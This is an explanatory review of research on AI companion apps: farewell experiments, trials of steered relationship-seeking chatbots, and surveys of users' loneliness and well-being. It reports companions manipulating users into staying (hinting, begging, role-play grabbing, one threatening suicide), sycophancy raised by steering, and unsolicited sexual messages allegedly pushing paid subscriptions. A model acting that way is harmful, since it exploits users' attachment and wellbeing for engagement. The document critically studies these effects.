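To test whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep users chatting, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 American adults to talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was chosen at random from a plain farewell and five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined they were using the app, and rated how likely they were to stop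 using it.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

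People stayed longer after every manipulative reply than after the plain farewell. They stayed longest after the hint, about six times as long, though this was only an extra minute and a half.

Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain the extra engagement. Participants reported how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and those who stayed after the hint did so largely out of curiosity. Anger helped explain the extra messages in all five manipulative conditions, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick objection and leaving. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants were polite about it, so some of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave without being rude.

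People's reports of their own feelings are fairly weak evidence of why they stayed, particularly because curiosity and enjoyment tended to rise and fall together. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people is more convincing. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57, the same as after a plain farewell. The enjoyment questions asked whether continuing would be fun, so they measured what people expected when they decided to stay, not whether they enjoyed the extra minute.

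Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to stop using the app, to warn others about it and to think that the company deserved to be sued. One participant in the Jessie experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and compared it to a bad ex. The hint held people the longest but did not measurably increase any of these reactions. A company that watched for complaints would probably remove the begging and keep the hint. Under Chai's labelling rule, with K set at 3, many of those hints would count as good replies and nearly all the plain farewells as bad ones.

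The participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier, so these effects did not require attachment. The hint worked equally well when the first conversation was cut to five minutes. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that engagement can rise without any rise in expected enjoyment, but they provide little evidence about the first premise. An attached user might find it harder to leave a companion that pleads with them to stay, or might be used to the pleas and find them easier to ignore.

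### Users who are already attached

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the findings don't depend only on memory. The companions coaxed these users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

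Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they benefit the product by using people's impulse to look after a relationship. We can't estimate from this study how common they are, because it is small and the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had already posted about their experiences. But it does show that people in long relationships with these chatbots also encounter the behaviour found in the farewell audit. Someone who stays because their companion has threatened suicide counts as a returning user in the retention figures.

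Service outages are another way to study attachment, because the user doesn't choose the separation. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model classified as probably relevant to teenagers. One user reported a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. An outage would annoy someone with a mere habit, but panic is much closer to the separation distress that psychologists look for.

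Other posts describe pressure not to leave. One user's character acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. A third used a companion almost every day at the expense of sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the number they found can't show how common these problems are among teenagers. They also relied on a classifier's uncertain estimates of the writers' ages. Still, the individual posts are good evidence that some people return to a companion app partly because being without it is painful.

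### Star ratings and store reviews

The evidence for the first premise is much weaker for ratings. None of these studies compares the star ratings that attached and unattached users give the same app. The closest evidence is in Liu and colleagues' appendix, where people who used their chatbot more often also scored it higher on a usability questionnaire (a correlation of 0.25), as did people who had longer sessions (0.20). But usability is roughly how easy a product is to use, and frequent users may find an app easier because they have had more practice.

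Attachment may also be unable to raise star ratings much, since most rated replies on Chai already had the maximum. It could still affect the average rating by changing which users rate replies or how often they do, which would be a weighting error.

People use store reviews both to praise and to complain. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of Replika reviews by Siemon and colleagues (2022), which found that people often used the app to cope with loneliness and that long-term use was beneficial. We would expect these findings if Replika helps lonely people, but also if the people it didn't help had left without writing a review.

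The complaints come from *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews that describe unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. One reviewer had installed the app to discuss personal problems. Others wanted a platonic companion and were surprised when the conversation suddenly became sexual, or were outraged by unsolicited photo exchanges. Some accused the company of using sexual content to push them towards a paid subscription. Twenty-one reviews, or 2.6% of those in the study, criticised the company's policies, so the study must include about 800 reviews.

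Users who feel harmed by a companion app do complain, so it is wrong to argue that they never notice. But an unwanted sexual message is a sudden, obvious harm, often to someone who wanted something quite different from the app. Ruth's friendships faded over many months, with no single moment that might have prompted her to complain. The reviews are evidence that ratings respond to sudden, obvious harm, but they don't show whether ratings also respond to gradual harm like Ruth's.

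Attachment could even lower ratings, given how MiniMax's long-term users reacted to new models behind familiar characters. Without a direct comparison, we can't be confident whether attachment raises or lowers ratings. A company could find out by adding just a few questions about attachment to its rating prompt.

### What causes what

Attachment and heavy use clearly go together in the survey, but there are at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for satisfaction data.

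Loneliness might lead people both to use the app more and to bond with it. The company's numbers would then partly measure how lonely its customers are, and could rise because lonelier people signed up, even if the product hadn't changed. The weak correlations between loneliness and use are evidence against this. However, Liu and colleagues surveyed only regular users, so if loneliness mainly affects who becomes a regular user, they would have missed most of its effect.

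Alternatively, use might create attachment. Liu and colleagues find it plausible that time spent talking allows a bond to deepen. *How AI Companionship Develops* also found that engagement was among the factors most strongly associated with a companion's psychological impact on users, along with how much they felt it had a mind of its own and how much they experienced it as a relationship. If use does create attachment, anything that lengthens a conversation, including a hint from the companion when the user says goodbye, could make the user more attached later.

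The ChatGPT data offer some evidence against that explanation. Phang and colleagues tracked heavy users for up to three months, and for most of those with at least 14 days of use, the emotional signs stayed level or became less frequent. Only a small group showed a clear increase. But the people tracked were already heavy users at the start, so any bond may have formed earlier. A general assistant also encourages bonds less than a companion app does.

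The third explanation is that the product is good. People would want to use a well-written, attentive chatbot and would also grow fond of it. The correlation between usability and frequency of use fits this explanation, although fondness may also lead people to rate usability higher. If this explanation is right, longer use and higher ratings reflect quality, and the attachment is a harmless side effect.

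All three could operate at once, and there may also be a feedback loop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human contact. If so, using a companion might cause some of the loneliness that leads people to use it more.

Surveys of existing users can't separate these explanations very well, but experiments that change the chatbot can. In a 28-day trial that Phang and colleagues also describe, 981 people used randomly assigned versions of ChatGPT. Most used it for little more than the required five minutes a day. The heaviest tenth of users had most often been assigned a voice with a deliberately engaging personality and no set task. This suggests that personality can affect how long people talk, although the freedom to discuss anything may have mattered just as much. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of the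 companion's behaviour more directly by randomly assigning people to AIs that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship.

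## Wanting an AI companion more while liking it less

Companies treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction because people usually enjoy the things they keep going back to, but the urge to return can grow even as enjoyment falls. Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing AI models), designed their trial to find out whether this happens with AI that seeks a relationship.

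### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. Suppose a commuter downloads a puzzle game and loves it for two weeks. By the third month he opens it before he has found a seat and gets irritable when his phone battery dies, but he would tell a friend who asked that the game had become rather dull. A company that counted his sessions would think he liked the game more than ever. Asking him to rate it every week would have shown that his enjoyment was falling.

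The distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on drug addiction. In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed that the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system produces wanting, for drugs and for other rewards, but not the pleasure of consuming them (*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*, 2024). In their theory, repeated drug use makes this system hypersensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it, so an addicted person can crave the drug more and more without enjoying it more. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) adds that the brain systems for wanting are larger and more robust than those for pleasure.

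Kirk and colleagues borrowed the terms "wanting" and "liking" but did not study participants' brains. They measured wanting mainly by asking people how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. This measure is imperfect because people also feel sad when something they simply enjoyed ends. The trial can show whether reported enjoyment and reported attachment move in different directions, but not whether AI companions affect people the way drugs do.

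### How the trial worked

The main study enrolled 2,028 UK adults and asked them to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in the spring of 2025. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final day. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them returned about a month later to answer more questions. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to one or the other, so differences between the two studies are weaker evidence than differences within either one.

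Each participant talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, and the researchers created them with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding.

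Larger multipliers strengthen the vector's effect, and negative ones reverse it. The trial used multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved normally, and at 1 it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, disclosed things about itself and acted as if it were invested in the user.

An instruction such as "be warm" would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for less friendliness, models following written instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

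As a side effect, the vector raised the model's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who preferred the warmer versions may therefore have been responding partly to flattery.

The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy. In the policy conversations, the AI had instructions to argue for one side. Half of the versions remembered earlier conversations, as companion apps do, but memory made little difference to most results.

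After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was. Every Friday they answered questions about attachment. They completed well-being questionnaires at the start and end of the month, and said how likely they were to seek out AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in future.

### Ratings fell while attachment grew

Kirk and colleagues mainly compare the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, leaving out the unmodified model. All the measures below run from 0 to 100.

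| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.44 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Likeable | +7.40 | Lead shrank |
| Helpful | +0.22 (consistent with no difference) | Lead stayed about the same |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.34 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
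| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | Measured only at the start and end |

The relationship-seeking AI lost most of its lead in engagingness by the twentieth session, but people didn't come to dislike it. Its rating fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The relationship-avoiding AI's rating rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. On the last day, people still found the relationship-seeking AI more engaging.

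Relationships normally become less exciting over time, but people usually feel better understood by old friends than by new ones. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar gain with the AI and found that participants instead felt less understood by it as the weeks passed. This is a good reason to doubt that the fall in enjoyment was just the normal course of a friendship.

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and the weekly rise was about 1.2 points greater with the warmest version than with the least warm. However, most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. Attachment may have been building earlier without people noticing it until the end was near, or people may just dislike endings. An ordinary dislike of endings would affect all versions, so it explains the general rise better than the difference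 between versions.

The effect on future intentions seems to need repeated sessions. After only one session, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking AI were about as interested in AI companionship a month later as people who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one (a difference of 0.63 points, which could easily be chance). The question was about AI assistants in general, so the +5.83 in the main study means that people were more open to this kind of contact, not necessarily that they missed the AI they had been talking to.

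Gausen's (2025) talk on the AI Security Institute's research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes people who "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". That slightly overstates the result, because the trial recorded what people expected to do and didn't follow up to see whether they did it.

### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

The version at 0.5 scored highest for engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship. At full strength, the AI was less appealing and people became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood or gushes about the user may cause similar discomfort.

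This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people resist the most extreme forms of relationship-seeking. But the version people liked best also produced the most attachment, so a company that adjusted its chatbot to maximise ratings would have arrived at that version without trying to increase attachment. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored 0.27 on the same scale. These were mostly general-purpose models, and a companion app might score higher.

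### The goodbye test

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested participants' behaviour. At the end of the study, they told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye gave up some of their own time.

In the main study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI. Their separation distress averaged 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But politeness explains some of the goodbyes, since 28% of people in the single-session study also said goodbye after less than an hour with the AI.

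On average, relationship-seeking AI did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding AI (p = 0.389). Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, which fits the questionnaires, but also common with the coldest. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a formal system would react to a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

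Curiosity is a plausible explanation, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result. The trial's most direct behavioural check therefore only partly supports the claim that relationship-seeking increases attachment, and the evidence for that claim still comes mostly from self-reports.

### How many people wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide the pattern that matters most here. If liking falls among some people while wanting rises among others, the averages will diverge although nobody has experienced both changes. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each person, one for liking (engagingness and likeability) and one for wanting (separation distress), and sorted people by the direction of each:

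| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| **Wanting fell** | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The paper has two versions with slightly different figures. In the other version, the group that wanted the AI more and liked it less was 23.0%. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as a signal of "dependency formation".

Chance alone could produce a figure of nearly a quarter, so the percentage can't show that these users are becoming dependent. Even if participants' feelings never changed, slight differences in their answers from week to week would make each person's trends slope up or down. If the wanting and liking trends were unrelated, about a quarter of people would land in each of the four groups. Wanting is especially prone to this problem because each person's trend depends on just four answers to one question.

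The table also contains evidence that liking and wanting tend to move together. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were independent, 29% of participants (0.682 × 0.425) would have wanted the AI more while liking it less. The actual figure is lower, so participants whose wanting rose were more likely than others to like the AI more too.

Comparing people assigned to different versions of the AI gives better evidence, because random variation in their answers should produce the worrying pattern about equally often whether the AI was warm or cold. In the version of the paper that reports 23.0%, relationship-seeking AI raised the odds of this pattern by a factor of 1.28. With an average of 23%, that means about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding AI and 25% with relationship-seeking AI showed the pattern, or roughly one extra person in every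 23.

That difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The reported p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. The other version of the paper reports a somewhat stronger result (an odds ratio of 1.32 and a one-sided p-value of 0.012).

The effect was larger in the comparison closest to using a companion app. In the version of that comparison with the stronger result, Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. They estimated one extra case for every 12 people (an odds ratio of 1.63).

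The researchers also compared the size of the gap between each person's trends in wanting and liking, not just the directions, and found clear differences of around half a standard deviation. This avoids turning tiny changes into categories, but the gap can also widen when liking falls and wanting stays the same. Relationship-seeking AI probably makes the pattern more common, although the trial doesn't establish how many people are truly affected.

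### A better mood but no better month

People felt more positive after talking to relationship-seeking AI than to relationship-avoiding AI, but only by 2.89 points out of 100. This difference faded with repeated conversations.

After four weeks, relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effects were −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health and +0.05 for social health, with margins of error narrow enough to make effects much above a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. But a month is short, and the effects of gaining or losing a friendship might not show up on a questionnaire by then.

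The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. The difference was small (the margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.17), but it was in the opposite direction from what one would expect if confiding in a chatbot were good for people.

Kirk and colleagues then used the single-session study to test whether the emotional conversations had done harm. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were 0.16 standard deviations better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm but lacked a benefit that the policy conversations had. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and it isn't clear why discussing topics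 like NHS reform with a chatbot would make people feel better. Other trials have tested the effects of chatbots on well-being more directly.

### What a company's records would have shown

If a company had run this trial on its own app to choose between a warm chatbot and a cold one, its conclusion would have depended heavily on which measure it used and when.

Ratings from the first session alone would have given the warm version an 11-point lead in engagingness, more than twice its lead at session 20. A company that tests new versions for a day or two would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm chatbot later on. Training data has the same problem if people judge replies in short, isolated conversations.

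Ratings from the same people over several weeks would have shown the decline. But they wouldn't have changed the decision, since people still rated the warm version higher on the last day. A live app would also have no ratings from users who had got bored and left.

The trial can't show what would have happened to retention, because the researchers paid people to come back. If greater interest in AI companionship had also led people to keep using the app, the warm version would have done as well or better on day-30 retention, and the company would have had no sign that its users were enjoying it less. If users had instead left because they were enjoying it less, lower retention would have revealed part of the problem.

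The wording of the rating question also matters. A company that asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would have found no reason to prefer the warm version. A prompt like Replika's "How does this conversation make you feel?" would probably have favoured it. Relationship-seeking raised the satisfaction people signalled but did not leave them measurably better off after a month.

The results also complicate the premise that attachment raises ratings, because participants' ratings of the relationship-seeking AI fell as their separation distress increased. Attachment might still have slowed the decline, and people who are attached may well give higher ratings than people who aren't. But the trial gives more support to the idea that attachment keeps people coming back than to the idea that it raises their ratings.

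Lonelier participants showed the same pattern. Those who started with worse social health found the AI less engaging (by 2.9 points per standard deviation) but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards (by 3.2 points). An app with many lonely users might therefore get slightly lower ratings but stronger demand, and a company that relied on return visits would consider this a success.

### Whether the results apply to real companion apps

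The participants were paid members of the public who talked about assigned subjects, on a schedule, with an AI they hadn't chosen. Most companion app users pick their own character, talk when they feel like it, and may continue for years. The model was also old and small by the standards of 2026, and people might stay interested in a more capable one for longer or become more attached to it.

These differences could push the results in either direction. People who started out keen on relationship-seeking AI reported much more attachment in the trial, often by over 15 points, and such people are probably common on companion apps. Heavy AI users also reported more separation distress and far more interest in future companionship. However, the trial ran 104 tests for whether particular groups responded differently to the companion-like conditions, and none was statistically significant after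 correction for multiple testing. Enthusiasts became more attached to whichever AI they got, which is a reason to expect more attachment on real apps, but not necessarily a larger effect of relationship-seeking.

No other research team appears to have repeated the trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day ChatGPT trial, but it concerns loneliness and contact with other people, not whether liking and wanting diverge.

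The closest later evidence supports the part of the claim about wanting an AI companion more. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose right after the conversation, so the researchers acknowledge that the effect may not last.

Interviews with companion users suggest that demand does not always rise. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one participant created a character to help with a new job in healthcare and gradually began talking to her about everything else. Another compared the companion to "a little zoo that lives in my computer", which they still liked to check on now and then. Others stopped needing theirs once a difficult period had passed. A four-week trial that paid participants to keep attending daily appointments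 could not have shown users drifting away like this.

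## Whether attached users are better off

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a warm chatbot for a month raised participants' ratings and attachment but didn't measurably change their emotional or social health. Those participants hadn't been looking for a companion, though, and someone who installs Replika because they are very lonely has more to gain. If attached users benefit about as much as their ratings and renewals suggest, the rating error is small and the second premise, that higher ratings and renewals don't reflect benefit, is false.

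### Less lonely after fifteen minutes

The best evidence in the apps' favour is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 296 people each spent 15 minutes in one of five conditions. UX Tigers, a site about software design, lists these as talking to an AI companion, talking to the same companion after hearing that it was human, talking to a real person, watching YouTube and doing nothing. Chou reports in *AI Companion Apps, Loneliness, and the Way Back to Humans* that talking to the companion lowered loneliness by about 20 percentage points and talking to the human stranger lowered it by 19. Watching YouTube lowered it far less.

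In a longer experiment, people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. According to Chou, they reported loneliness about 16 points lower than people who did not talk to it. One participant told the researchers that "it feels really amazing to have someone (or something, I guess) listen".

The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness and that a helpful but unfeeling one had a small effect. A helpful, friendly and empathetic chatbot had the largest effect, and De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the relief to users feeling heard. The warmth that encourages attachment therefore also seems to provide the comfort, so making companion apps colder could make them less comforting.

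Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary from another business school, reports that participants expected less relief than they got. So people don't automatically overestimate what a companion does for them. However, only their forecasts before a conversation were too low, and those differ from ratings given after months of attachment.

These experiments are good evidence that the relief is real while it lasts. A person who is less lonely for part of every evening has gained something, just as a painkiller is worth having even though it heals nothing. The experiments don't show whether that person is any less lonely by the end of the year. De Freitas argues in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* that most people who turn to the best of these apps for loneliness get what they want, but adds that we don't yet know whether the apps will isolate them from other people.

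### Students who credited Replika with stopping suicidal thoughts

Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Chou reports that 90% of them were lonely, far more than in typical student samples, and that 3%, or about 30 people, credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts.

We shouldn't dismiss these accounts. A student who was thinking about suicide, opened the app and then stopped knows much about that night that no questionnaire would capture. But she can't know what would have happened without the app. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and she might have phoned a friend instead. The survey also had no comparison group, and it would tend to miss students who had deleted Replika because they found it useless or harmful.

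Even if only a tenth of the 30 are right about the cause, Replika helped three people in a thousand through a suicidal crisis. That is a very large benefit for a consumer app, and it could outweigh a slight loss of well-being among hundreds of others. The average benefit, E[b], can therefore be positive even if most users would be a little better off without the app.

Some evidence also suggests lasting relief. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study that compared people who talked to Replika with a group who had counselling, mental health events and extra attention from their teachers. The two groups began about equally lonely, but the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults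 who talked to a chatbot. A fall without a comparison group is weaker evidence, because people often join such programmes at a low point and would have improved anyway.

### A chatbot, another student or a journal

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes the most direct test of whether people's feelings about a chatbot match how much it helps them. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen first-year student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. They completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the study and on day 15, according to UBC Psychology.

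The table adds details from 404 Media on messages, Chou on closeness, Metko on mood and later use, and Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI* on how much loneliness changed.

| | Another student | Chatbot | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per day | 8–10 | 8–10 | One sentence |
| Closeness to partner | About the same as chatbot | About the same as student | No partner |
| Negative mood | Lower than journal group | Lower than journal group | Comparison group |
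| Fall in loneliness | About 9% | About 2% | About the same as chatbot |
| Kept talking in the week afterwards | More than twice the chatbot group's share | Less than half the student group's share | No partner |

Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day, even though Sam seemed as good as a person when judged by how close the students felt to it. An analysis of the messages, which PsyPost also covers, found that Sam showed more empathy than the human partners.

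How close students felt was a poor guide to how much they benefited. Li's explanation is that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". A simpler possibility is that a student who texts another first-year gains an acquaintance on the same campus, someone to sit next to in a lecture, which Sam can't offer however good its replies are.

Return visits were a more reliable measure. Once the students were free to stop, those with a human partner were more than twice as likely to continue, so voluntary use pointed to the option that had helped. This counts against the view that behaviour is always misleading. However, some students may have replied out of politeness, and a company wouldn't usually learn much from such a comparison because it tests versions of its chatbot against each other rather than against a human.

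The study measured closeness, not satisfaction, and its participants used an assigned chatbot for two weeks. The results may differ for people who have spent a year with a chatbot they chose. The participants were also first-semester students, who, unlike a housebound widower, are surrounded by potential friends they could text.

### Trials lasting about a month

Fang and colleagues report a 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT in which researchers randomly assigned participants a topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and a medium (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). The assigned topics changed what people talked about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that 43.1% of conversations in the personal-topic group involved emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended group.

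Chou reports that these assigned differences barely affected the outcomes. Critics of chatbots usually quote the finding that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, so a participant whose relationship was falling apart that month might have talked more because she was lonely. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using it made people lonelier on average.

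A company should care about that correlation even if heavy use caused none of the loneliness. Heavy users supply more of the data and were doing worse than light users, so long hours of use don't show that a user is doing well.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with a control group who played word games. It found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships after 21 days. However, it had only 183 participants, and a rough calculation suggests that a trial of that size would often miss any effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. People who wanted social contact more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported greater effects on their relationships with friends and family.

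Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) found harm in a much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked a random group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a general AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group still rated their conversations as pleasant, more so than the control group did.

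That is very close to the pattern the argument predicts, in which people enjoy the conversations and end up worse off. The harm may have been small, though, because a trial with 12,000 people can detect very small effects. These people also used general tools, and only because researchers asked them to. One of the researchers, Louis Fréget, suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong rumination. If so, the harm may come from dwelling on personal matters every day for a month, which a diary could also encourage. A third group that kept a diary, as in Li's study, would have helped settle this.

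In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants, for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being didn't measurably change. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after regaining access, the difference in loneliness remained.

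These people mainly used ChatGPT for work and information, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. An AI can therefore displace human contact without any attachment, by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked someone they know. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps are a special case. But participants knew which group they were in, and they had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would have found it hardest to stop.

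### People who had already chosen a companion

Few of the people in these trials were attached to a companion in the way Ruth might be. Researchers can find such people by surveying the apps' users, but without random assignment they can't easily tell cause from effect.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. It measured well-being with six questions covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

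Users who named companionship as their main reason for using the app scored 0.48 lower on the study's standardised measure of well-being. If that figure is in standard deviations, it is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 32nd. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or confided in it heavily. Overall, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being. A company that treated heavy use as a sign of well-being would therefore have been roughly right about users who came for entertainment but wrong about those who came for companionship.

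They would also have been hard to tell apart, because only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. The survey can't establish that, because it compared different people at one point in time. It also found that users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and having few close relationships could lower well-being by itself.

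Several of the same researchers then followed Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Users' initial engagement with chatbots was not directly associated with their later well-being, but the researchers found an indirect link. People who were still engaging heavily a year later spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

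The path is statistically significant but very weak. One standard deviation more intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and one standard deviation less contact with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplied together, these give a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice in their own life. The researchers also measured contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so low well-being may have led people to see others less, rather than the reverse. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, perhaps including some who had got bored and others who were doing badly.

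*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used Reddit posts to compare people before and after they took up Replika. The researchers identified 3,451 active users from phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything they had posted for a year on either side of their first post in a Replika forum. They matched them with similar people who posted about Alexa or Google Assistant, or about neither, and then compared the changes in each group. For example, if posts about loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users but from 4% to 5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

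After joining, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, including grief. They also used more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The comparison groups help rule out a general trend on Reddit as the cause, but not a crisis in the user's own life that led them to Replika. The researchers paraphrase one user as writing that they had been losing friends and wanted to know whether Replika could help. Someone in that position would probably have written more about loneliness that year with or without the app. People may also say more about their loneliness once they find a forum where others do, and talking about it might be good for them.

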